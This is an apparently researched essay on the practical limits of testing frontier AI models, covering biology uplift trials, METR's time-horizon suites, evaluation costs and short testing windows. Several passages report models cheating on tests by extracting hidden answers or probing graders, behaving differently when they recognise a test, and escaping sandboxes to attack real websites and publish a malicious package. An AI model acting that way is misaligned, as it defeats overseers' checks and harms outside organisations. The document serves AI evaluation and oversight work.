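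Hiring 40 people instead of 20 would halve the calendar time without changing the total working hours. That may be possible in software engineering, but in virology, or in hacking that requires a security clearance, a tester may not find even 20 qualified people with half their week free.

Models can also improve a lot in eight weeks. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that only two months separated GPT-5.2 from Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated time horizon twice as long. Still, testers can collect a baseline before a model exists and reuse it for every model given the same test, whereas an uplift study has to wait until participants can use the model.

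### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest published laboratory trial of AI help for biology novices took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). A group called Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use AI models as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

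From 26 June to 22 August, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks that together model how someone might make a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or gave them instructions beyond the goal of each task, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

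The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the safety classifiers that can block dangerous biology requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before learning which group they were in. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed all three central tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%), so there was no sign that AI helped people finish. Results on the individual tasks were a little more favourable to AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, although a gap of that size could be due to chance. AI users also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

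Hong and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes both a small decrease in the likelihood of success and a large increase. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it probably gives a better idea of the models' effect.

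The trial's main weakness was statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. The planners had assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the central tasks. For a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large, they needed about 75 people in each group. But the tasks were much harder for novices than expert opinion and pilot tests had suggested. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 12%.

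A standard sample-size calculation suggests that the trial would need around 450 people per group, or 900 in all, to have a 90% chance of detecting that doubling. With the same laboratory and staff, Active Site would have to run the eight-week trial about six times to test that many people. A larger pilot might have revealed the problem earlier, but it would have needed its own participants and weeks of laboratory time.

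Even as it stood, the trial took a lot of work. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, or about 22,600 hours in total, which is seven times the labour in Chan's baselining estimate. At an assumed wage of $20 an hour, their time alone would cost around $450,000. The researchers also needed an ethics review, safety training, a fully equipped laboratory and an advisory board that included virology and national security experts. On the second day they added an easier pass mark for the first task, which tested pipetting, because too few people were meeting the original one.

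The records of what participants did are more informative than the main result. AI models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials when people tried to assemble DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone. Heavy users of AI did no better at growing cells than light users, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work.

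Hong and colleagues published the results on 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session and nearly eight months after the first. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. They got access to GPT-5 about two weeks before the trial ended, and to Claude Opus 4.1 four days before. The trial did not test Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2, which were all public by the time the paper appeared, or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that month.

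Researchers can test people without a laboratory by giving them biology problems to solve on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 novices this way. Ten came from subjects such as English and philosophy and worked through written and multiple-choice questions over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and each typically did one longer coding task. Such a study needs far less equipment, but it can't show whether a participant would contaminate cells in a laboratory.

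### METR's productivity trials

Uplift studies can also measure whether AI speeds up software work, which matters for the risk that AI will accelerate its own development. METR ran a trial from February to June 2025 with experienced open-source developers, who listed real tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether the developer could use AI, then compared how long tasks took when AI was allowed and when it wasn't.

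Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. Rein said on the AXRP podcast that the developers had also badly misjudged how AI affected their speed. A survey would therefore have given METR the wrong answer, which is a strong argument for running the experiment.

METR started a second trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered more than 800 tasks across 143 software projects. METR (2026) reported in February that this time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones took 4% less. Both margins of error were wide enough that AI could still have slowed people down. METR considered these figures unreliable because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI.

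A growing number of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided submitting work that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without, and another finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the raw results understate the true speed-up as a result.

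METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to accept the restriction. Higher pay might bring some of them back, but it would not make their time easier to measure. Some developers now run several AI agents at once or do other work while an agent is busy, and they found it hard to say how much time they had spent on any one task.

People often worry that uplift studies take too long. METR's second trial had another problem, because a design that had worked six months earlier stopped working once AI became part of people's normal work. Biology novices are easier to study in this respect because they have no established way of working to give up. That may change as people get used to asking a model about everything.

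By November 2026, METR was trying a design in which every participant uses AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for training an AI model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

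This avoids having to persuade anyone to work without AI, and a study that asks for eight hours of each person's time could plausibly fit into a few weeks. But it compares one model with another, so it can't measure how much either helps compared with no AI. It also covers only one task. A developer could learn something from it about whether a new model is much more useful than the last one, provided the earlier model's effect is already known.

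### Whether the results can come in time

The best reason to run uplift studies is that other evidence can be very misleading about what people will manage to do. Hong and colleagues note that leading models were already outperforming experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks. Both predictions were much too high, as was the expected benefit from AI. Without the trial, policymakers would have had little reason to doubt these forecasts.

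Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants were not attackers, and they had eight weeks, limited training and no special software to help them use the models. A determined group with more time might get much more out of the same models, although it would also have to gather the materials and divide the process into separate tasks, which the researchers had done in advance.

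The delay matters most when the result is reassuring. If a study finds that an older model gives novices substantial help with something dangerous, a stronger successor will probably help at least as much, and a developer can act on that without waiting for a new trial. But if the older model gave little help, the successor might still give a lot. A company deciding whether to release a model usually wants a finding of little help, and that finding becomes unreliable as soon as the models improve.

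A developer could start a trial with an early version of a new model, but further training might change the model before the trial ended. The developer could also save most of the six months between the last session and the paper by publishing faster than Active Site did, or by acting on results before publication. The laboratory work would still take eight weeks, and Hong and colleagues suggest that future studies may need to run even longer so that more novices have time to finish.

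For most release decisions, then, uplift studies are more useful for interpreting cheaper tests than for clearing a particular model. The 2025 trial is a good reason not to treat a model's expert-level score on a written biology test as proof that a novice using it could do the laboratory work. Newer models may be better at helping with the tasks that held participants back, such as choosing the right DNA sequences, and checking that would take another trial, so how much to discount a 2026 model's score is a matter of judgement.

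## Running a test on a new model in the time allowed

Once a test has working tasks and human times to compare against, someone has to run it on each new model, often in the last days before release. METR has given the fullest public description of such a run, which it uses to measure time horizons. The model's part should in theory take about a day, but the whole process typically takes METR at least one to two weeks.

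### One run from start to finish

METR first needs access to the model. Testers usually reach an unreleased model through an API, which lets their software send requests to the developer's computers. METR has to control who can use the API and fix whatever breaks because it behaves differently from earlier models' APIs. For a model that anyone can download, METR looks for a hosting company that runs it correctly and keeps no copy of the requests, so that METR's private tasks don't leak. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides have secrets to protect, the developer's model and the evaluator's unpublished test.

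METR then works on elicitation with a small set of practice tasks, which it keeps separate from the test tasks because testers who tuned their tools on those could overestimate the model's abilities. METR uses the practice tasks to choose a scaffold. This may be a general one such as ReAct, where the model alternates between reasoning and using a tool, or a company's own coding product, such as Claude Code or Codex.

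A model's score can depend heavily on the scaffold used in the test. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, with a proprietary scaffold, but only 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. A tester who had time to try only the standard scaffold would have measured a score more than a third lower.

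Testers also have to decide which failures to fix, and METR published guidelines for this in March 2024. METR calls a failure spurious if it has little to do with the model's ability. For example, the scaffold may cut off part of the instructions, or the model may refuse on ethical grounds or submit an unchecked answer with most of its budget left. Testers should fix spurious failures, even those that first appear in the final runs, by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success.

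If the model misunderstands a difficult technical concept, testers should try to improve it on the practice tasks but still count the failure in the final score. METR leaves more room for judgement when a fix might cause other problems. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget, but hurrying it could make it careless on other tasks.

METR wants the score to reflect what someone could get out of the model with moderate effort, since a thief or an ingenious user could fix the same failures that testers can. Under its guidelines, testers keep going until they have fixed every spurious failure on the practice tasks and dealt with all other major types of failure, or with the five most important ones if new types keep appearing. This rule makes elicitation hard to schedule, because nobody knows in advance how many types of failure will turn up. METR had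 not yet carried out a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations only somewhat informed guesses.

Once the set-up is settled, METR starts six separate attempts at every task, about 1,000 runs in all. A model may solve a task once and fail it the next time, so a single attempt can easily miss a rare success. If the model has a 10% chance of solving a task, one attempt will fail 90% of the time, and all six will fail 53% of the time (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). For a harmful ability, a 10% success rate may be enough to worry about, because an attacker can often try again.

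These runs could finish in a day if done in parallel, but in practice the software that runs the tasks breaks down, or a task turns out to need fixing, and METR has to start again. Other testers have the same trouble. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), a survey of evaluation costs, reports that errors in the test environment occurred in roughly 40% of runs on two benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a project that tests many models under shared conditions.

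After the runs finish, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, the small chunks of text it reads and writes, because a run that hit the token limit might have succeeded with a higher one. METR also looks for cheating. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff flag more by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before METR finalizes the scores.

Cheating can still leave a measurement in doubt. In a June 2026 summary of its pre-release test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) reported detecting a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. The measured time horizon varied widely depending on how METR detected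 and scored these attempts. More computing time wouldn't have helped much, since people had to judge what counted as cheating.

The 2024 guidelines set an even more laborious standard for review, under which testers should read every final run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why the model failed. If half of 1,000 runs fell short and each took ten minutes to read, the reading would take one full-time person 83 hours, or about two weeks. A team could share the work, but every member would have to know the tasks well.

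The AI Security Institute (AISI) gives similar estimates for its own tests in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before 2025, which describes three levels of testing. Automated tests can finish within a few days, but checking and reporting bring the total to one to two weeks. If the results are worrying, AISI moves on to manual elicitation and some expert red-teaming, which takes one to two weeks. For a large jump in ability, it may add full red-teaming and an uplift study, which it says can take several weeks. That looks optimistic for an uplift study, given that the biology trial in Cambridge needed eight weeks for its laboratory sessions alone.

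AISI called this scheme a work in progress and an ideal to aim for. To save time, it designs its experiments, approves them and drafts the report before a model arrives. Elicitation mostly has to wait, because testers can't know which prompts and tools suit a model they haven't used.

### What the runs cost

HAL's 21,730 attempts, covering nine models and nine benchmarks, cost about $40,000. That is less than $2 per attempt on average, but costs vary widely. One pass through GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step assistant tasks, costs from $7.80 to $2,829, depending on the model, scaffold and token limit. PaperBench, in which an agent has to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per model, including grading.

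At HAL's average cost per run, METR's 1,000 runs would cost less than $2,000. At $168 each, the typical cost of one attempt at Zero Energy by GPT-6.2 Astra, they would cost $168,000. As tests get longer and harder, planners should expect costs to move towards the higher figure.

Spending more doesn't reliably produce a higher score. On a set of 300 web tasks, one combination of model and scaffold scored 40% for $1,577, and another scored 42% for $171. In a separate comparison, the cost of running identical tasks differed 33-fold depending on how the agent was set up. This makes elicitation expensive as well as slow, because testers have to pay to run bad combinations before they can rule them out.

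HAL's $40,000 paid for only one attempt at each task. Eight attempts at each would cost

$40,000 × 8 = $320,000

and would shrink the random error from variation between attempts by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. Repeats also show how consistent a model is. On τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, performance could drop from 60% on a single attempt to 25% when the agent had to succeed eight times out of eight. If every task had the same 60% chance of success, the agent would manage eight in a row less than 2% of the time. It must therefore have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others, which one attempt per task can't reveal.

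Researchers have found ways to greatly shorten question-and-answer tests. One team cut the computing needed for HELM, a large collection of tests from Stanford, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Another team reduced the MMLU exam from 14,000 questions to 100, with an error of about 2%. This works because the differences between models often show up in a small share of the questions.

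Tests made up of multi-step tasks can't be shortened nearly as much. The best available shortcut keeps only the tasks that earlier agents passed 30% to 70% of the time, which cuts the cost by a factor of 2 to 3.5. At best, the $320,000 would fall to around $91,000. Each remaining task still requires a long series of steps, and the results vary from one attempt to the next. There is no general shortcut for tests that involve training a model from scratch.

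Even the smaller saving suits a leaderboard better than a safety decision. The researchers checked that their shortcuts still ranked the models correctly, but a capability threshold depends on how well a single model does. A filter based on past success also removes the tasks that earlier agents nearly always failed, and a dangerous new ability would probably show up first on those tasks.

### Models that recognise a test

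Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) gives figures for how much recognising a test can change a model's behaviour. In one experiment, Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing the passages in which o3 considered that it might be in a test raised its rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%.

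Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, reported in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognized that it was being tested 1% to 2% of the time, and some experimental models 20.6% of the time. He also described models searching for files with names like "grader.py" during tests. A year later, OpenAI reported more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

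Reading a model's reasoning won't catch every case where the model is aware of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model and found unstated awareness of being tested 6.5% of the time, while the model mentioned being in a test only 0.8% of the time.

All this adds work for testers, who have to search the reasoning for signs that the model recognized the test and make their scenarios more convincing. Ideally they would also repeat the test with the awareness suppressed, which would double the number of runs if they did it for every task. To suppress it, they need to edit the model's reasoning or alter its internal activity, and a normal API allows neither. Apollo Research therefore wants companies to give outside testers the same tools their own staff use for this, along with the model's unedited reasoning, access to its internal activity, the ability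 to fine-tune it and a version with fewer safeguards.

Apollo would benefit from deeper access, but the o3 experiment supports its case. Without the edit, the first test would have shown little more than half the misbehaviour the researchers found. The problem is most obvious in tests of what a model tends to do, but it can also affect capability tests if the model deliberately performs badly, which researchers call sandbagging.

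### Keeping the model inside the test

A hacking test needs an environment that the model can't leave, and several testers discovered in 2026 that theirs had gaps. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary for buyers of such tests, recounts the incidents. In one evaluation that the security company Irregular ran on an OpenAI model, the supposedly isolated environment could reach the internet. The target's made-up name happened to match a real website, and the model treated that site as part of the exercise and broke into it. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models escaped an isolated test by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software that supplied the test environment with code packages.

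Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 cybersecurity runs that summer and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. In one, a model solved an exercise by publishing a malicious package in a public software library, and real computers downloaded and ran it. Two of the affected organisations hadn't noticed the incidents until Anthropic told them.

Three cases in 141,000 runs is a very low rate, but Anthropic couldn't know that without checking every run. Checking by hand at one minute per run would have taken 2,350 hours, so the company presumably relied heavily on automated searches. Testers can't schedule this kind of work in advance, because the need for it only becomes clear after the test has finished.

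Routine security also takes time. AISI pays for regular attempts to break into its own systems, limits each group of staff to the information it needs, and uses code names for the companies and each round of testing. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher who estimated the price of longer human baselines, told Axios in July 2026 that stronger isolation helps but doesn't solve the problem, because it's hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than its builders.

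### The time outsiders get

Outside testers often have less time than these procedures need. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from six months for GPT-4 to days, sometimes less than a week. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* summarises the story and quotes a tester who called the change reckless. OpenAI replied that it still prioritised safety and used automated tools and tests on nearly final versions of its models.

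Testing time had probably shrunk somewhat less since GPT-4 than that comparison suggests. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers of o3 had received early versions as well as the launch candidates. Early access gives testers a chance to fix their tools. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the practice back to GPT-4.

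Like OpenAI, Anthropic has given outside evaluators little time. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Anthropic documentation cited in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations.

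In less than a week, testers can run finished, automated tests and look at the most alarming results. They usually can't complete METR's process or even the checking and reporting that come with AISI's lightest level of testing. Charnock and colleagues think that testers given up to three weeks find mostly obvious problems, because they usually have no time to adapt their methods, build a scaffold for the model or rerun failed tests. Twenty business days, or four working weeks, would cover METR's one-to-two-week process and leave some time to investigate surprises.

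In July 2026 some testers told Axios that they were getting far less time to test new models than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to the model, with a limit on how much they could use it.

A shared limit on simultaneous runs can use up most of a short testing window. Suppose a test needs 1,000 runs averaging two hours each. If the developer allows 80 runs at once, they will take 25 hours. If four testing groups split that limit equally, each can do only 20 at once, and the same runs will take 100 hours. That leaves 20 hours of a five-day window for elicitation and review, even if every run works the first time.

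Outsiders who investigate an incident can face similar limits. After the Hugging Face attack, two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit initially had two days at OpenAI, and later visits brought the total to six, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to cover that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Using AI to read the logs can help reviewers finish in a short window, but at least in August 2026 it made the analysis noticeably worse.

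### Why the windows are short

Developers have practical reasons to keep testing brief. Charnock and colleagues mention release dates, the staff time needed to supervise outsiders, and the risk that testers will leak trade secrets or ways around the model's safeguards. Starting early also has a scientific drawback, because a model can still change significantly in the 20 business days before release.

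Charnock and colleagues think companies could handle most of the security and staffing problems with methods from other industries, such as a dedicated contact person, accounts that expire automatically and secure rooms for reading documents. That seems plausible, but these methods help less with release dates, because every week of delay still loses the company sales and may let a competitor launch first.

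Chan thinks the underlying problem is that companies give access voluntarily, so testers have to stay on good terms with them. He told Axios that short windows, limited connections and expensive benchmarks all feel like consequences of this. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows this kind of dependence. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and disclosed at the top of its summary that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text.

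The arrangement remained voluntary after the leading American AI companies signed commitments at the White House in September 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the companies promised to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the document did not introduce any regulation.

Chan is probably right about much of this, but testers' own capacity is also a limit. METR's list of time horizons, last updated in May 2026, had no figures for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR attributes gaps in its coverage partly to its limited capacity. A guaranteed window of 20 business days would be of little use to a group with no staff free to run the test.

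### Testing during training

Hobbhahn argues that testing should no longer concentrate on the moment of release, because a capable model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal testing. The attack on Hugging Face is his best example. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says a test of the final version could not have caught it, since the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to warning signs, which testers can't learn from the model alone.

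Testing an early version of the model could also leave less work for the last few days before release. Testers could pick a scaffold and repair broken tasks on the early version, then repeat only the main runs on the final one. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on early versions, but it regards how similar the two versions must be as an unsolved question. Testers would also have to pay for and review another round of runs for each extra version.

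METR tried separating its work from release dates. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company instead of one model and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. This schedule lets testers plan ahead, but a model that appears just after one round may be in use for months before the next.

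In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI promised outside evaluators much longer access, similar to an employee's. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR researchers such access to its internal systems in October. Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay for this work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, so longer access doesn't necessarily make an evaluator more independent.

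On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with the research organisations Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is roughly 4,000 working hours if they all work full-time. They will investigate whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens in internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

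The other assignments are narrower. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Transluce has six weeks to examine how good OpenAI's own alignment tests are, with about eight more weeks planned for early 2027. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will study the internal workings of OpenAI's models. All of this work concerns what models tend to do and how well OpenAI can detect it, so the pilot gives no extra time to people who have to test a new model's ability in biology or hacking before its release.

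Access under the pilot is also much more restrictive than OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reports that OpenAI will choose which employees Apollo can talk to.

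By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI had interpreted the evaluation's entire scope as one part of one model's training. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned initial access and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reports that neither had publicly identified a specific request that OpenAI refused, so it's hard for outsiders to tell who is right. Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expects Apollo to report that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

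Four months is enough time to run most existing tests several times, but extra weeks won't help Apollo answer questions about training records it can't see. Under the agreement, Apollo can publish which questions it couldn't assess and explain how any redactions by OpenAI affected its conclusions.

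## Replacing tests that models have outgrown

More time to test a model helps little if the model passes nearly every task. A saturated test can still show that a model is able to do something, so a score of 98% is fine for a company that wants to advertise its model as a good programmer. But safety policies usually need evidence that a model can't do something dangerous, and that evidence has to come from tasks the model fails. If it fails hardly any, the score doesn't put a useful upper limit on its ability.

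Under METR's formula for time horizons, a test gets worse at distinguishing between models as they outgrow its tasks. If a test has ten tasks that would each take a skilled person 16 hours, and *β*, the steepness of the curve, is 1, a model with an 8-hour horizon should pass 3.3 of them on average, and a model with a 16-hour horizon should pass 5. If the horizons are 160 and 320 hours, the expected scores are 9.1 and 9.5. One horizon is still twice the other, but the gap in scores is now less than half a task, which luck or a single faulty task could hide.

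Karnofsky (2025) pointed out in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years* that creating any durable benchmark already seemed difficult by January 2025. Older benchmarks compared specialised systems with ordinary people on tasks such as image recognition. Newer ones compare general-purpose models with experts, and models have often caught up much faster than expected. Karnofsky worries that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limits, so policymakers may soon face a real danger that nobody can observe today.

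### METR's suite from 2025 to 2026

When METR published its first time-horizon suite in March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. Models reached eight hours about 11 months later. The suite had seemed likely to last longer, because some of its tasks would take a person eight hours or more and horizons had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, the three doublings from one hour to eight would have taken until around the end of 2026.

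The longer tasks that METR added on 29 January 2026 narrowed the margins of error for strong models' estimates. On the first suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 289 minutes, with an upper bound 4.4 times that figure. On the new suite, the estimate was 320 minutes, with an upper bound 2.3 times as high. METR (2026) still called the margins very wide and warned that the latest models could already do all but relatively few of the tasks.

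Replacing a test also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. The other 19 were no longer available, would have needed big changes to the scaffold, or had been too far behind the leaders to affect the trend. METR was also switching to AISI's Inspect software, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems to measure the effect. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in the old system. Claude Sonnet 4.5's estimated horizon was 122 minutes in the old system and 164 in the new, though the margins of error overlapped.

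The estimated speed of progress also rose. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the period since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty. Plans based on a doubling time should therefore allow for the next suite, which might give a different one.

The extra room lasted three weeks, until METR added Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February. METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had passed more than 80% of the tasks, and as Lee explains, METR needs tasks that a model can't solve to bracket its ability. The low end of the range would make Opus 4.6 about as capable as its predecessor, while the high end would mean it could do more than a week and a half of a person's work.

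Forecasters also had trouble keeping up. In mid-January, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, predicted that the longest horizon at the end of 2026 would be about 24 hours, and probably between 15 and 40. In early March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative, though she warned against taking the 12-hour figure literally.

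As models solve more of the tasks in a suite, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical technique that discourages extreme values when fitting a curve. METR (2026) reported in a note on its modelling assumptions that the correction cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% but had less effect on earlier ones. The earlier models had enough successes and failures to determine the curve closely, whereas the estimates for the newest models depended more on the statistical assumptions.

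On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. If a company had set a capability threshold at 40 hours, it could no longer have used those tasks to determine whether a leading model was below it.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November and extended the measurements with tasks estimated to take people far longer than the old ones. According to The Information's account of the results, cited in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and task length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates.

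METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models had to design AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research, but METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The best models still have room to improve on these tasks, but there are only a few of them, and people have to judge the results. Models may also outgrow them soon. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

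### The race between building and progress

Suppose a team starts a new suite today and needs *B* months to build it, while time horizons double every *D* months. By the time the suite is ready, horizons will have grown by a factor of

2^(*B*/*D*)

If a test suite takes nine months to build and the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, that length grows by a factor of 2^2.5, or about 5.7, during the build. A suite designed for models that can complete 40-hour tasks today would be finished when models can complete 226-hour tasks.

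Both starting values match the results METR reported in its November update. Nine months also seems a fair estimate of the build time. METR said in January that it was prioritising harder evaluations and published the new results almost ten months later, though its staff also had other work in that time.

The doubling time makes a large difference, and METR's data have supported several estimates of it. Each case in the table starts from a 40-hour horizon and assumes a suite of 50 tasks, with two people timed on each. All the tasks are of the length that models would complete half the time when the suite is finished.

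| Doubling time | Source of the estimate | Growth in nine months | Horizon on completion | Human hours for timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 2.6 times | 105 hours | 10,500 |
| 131 days | Since 2023, January 2026 suite | 4.3 times | 170 hours | 17,000 |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 5.7 times | 226 hours | 22,600 |
| 89 days | Since 2024, January 2026 suite | 8.5 times | 340 hours | 34,000 |

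Timing people on 40-hour tasks would take only 4,000 hours. The 22,600 hours at the November rate are about as many as the 153 participants in the Cambridge biology trial spent in total. At METR's old rate of $150 an hour, 22,600 hours would cost $3.4 million.

Time is a bigger problem than money. If 20 people each worked 20 hours a week, the timing alone would take 56 weeks, and models would improve another twelvefold in the meantime. A team that kept lengthening its tasks to match would never catch up. With 100 people, one for each attempt, the work could fit into about 11 weeks, but the team would have to find 100 specialists who were free at the same time and willing to spend 226 hours on one task. Some would fail, and the team would have to restart those attempts.

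Building the suite faster also reduces the human hours needed to time its tasks, because the tasks don't have to be as long. If the same team finished in four and a half months instead of nine, models would have a horizon of about 95 hours by then. Timing the tasks would take 9,500 human hours, less than half the number needed for the nine-month build.

The cheapest alternative to measuring how long tasks take people is to estimate it, as METR did for most of its new suite, but the estimates could be badly off. If they were consistently off by a factor of 2.3, the size of error ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon of today's 40-hour model could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. The growth factor of 5.7 would stay the same, so test builders would have to keep up with the same rate of growth while being much less sure how long their tasks need to be.

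### Cyber ranges and unwritten reasoning

Models outgrew AISI's cyber ranges in about seven months. AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat its small, weakly defended test network in April 2026. By mid-November, the two Astra models had beaten the much harder Zero Energy range.

Testers who count only completed attacks get little warning that a model is about to beat a range. A model can get better at each part of an attack for months and still score zero because one step is too hard. Once it can do that step, it may succeed nearly every time. METR's mix of short and long tasks gives earlier warning, as long as there are enough long ones. AISI will need a harder test to find out what the Astra models can't do. An obvious choice is a network with active defenders, which would probably cost more to run because somebody has to supply or simulate a security team.

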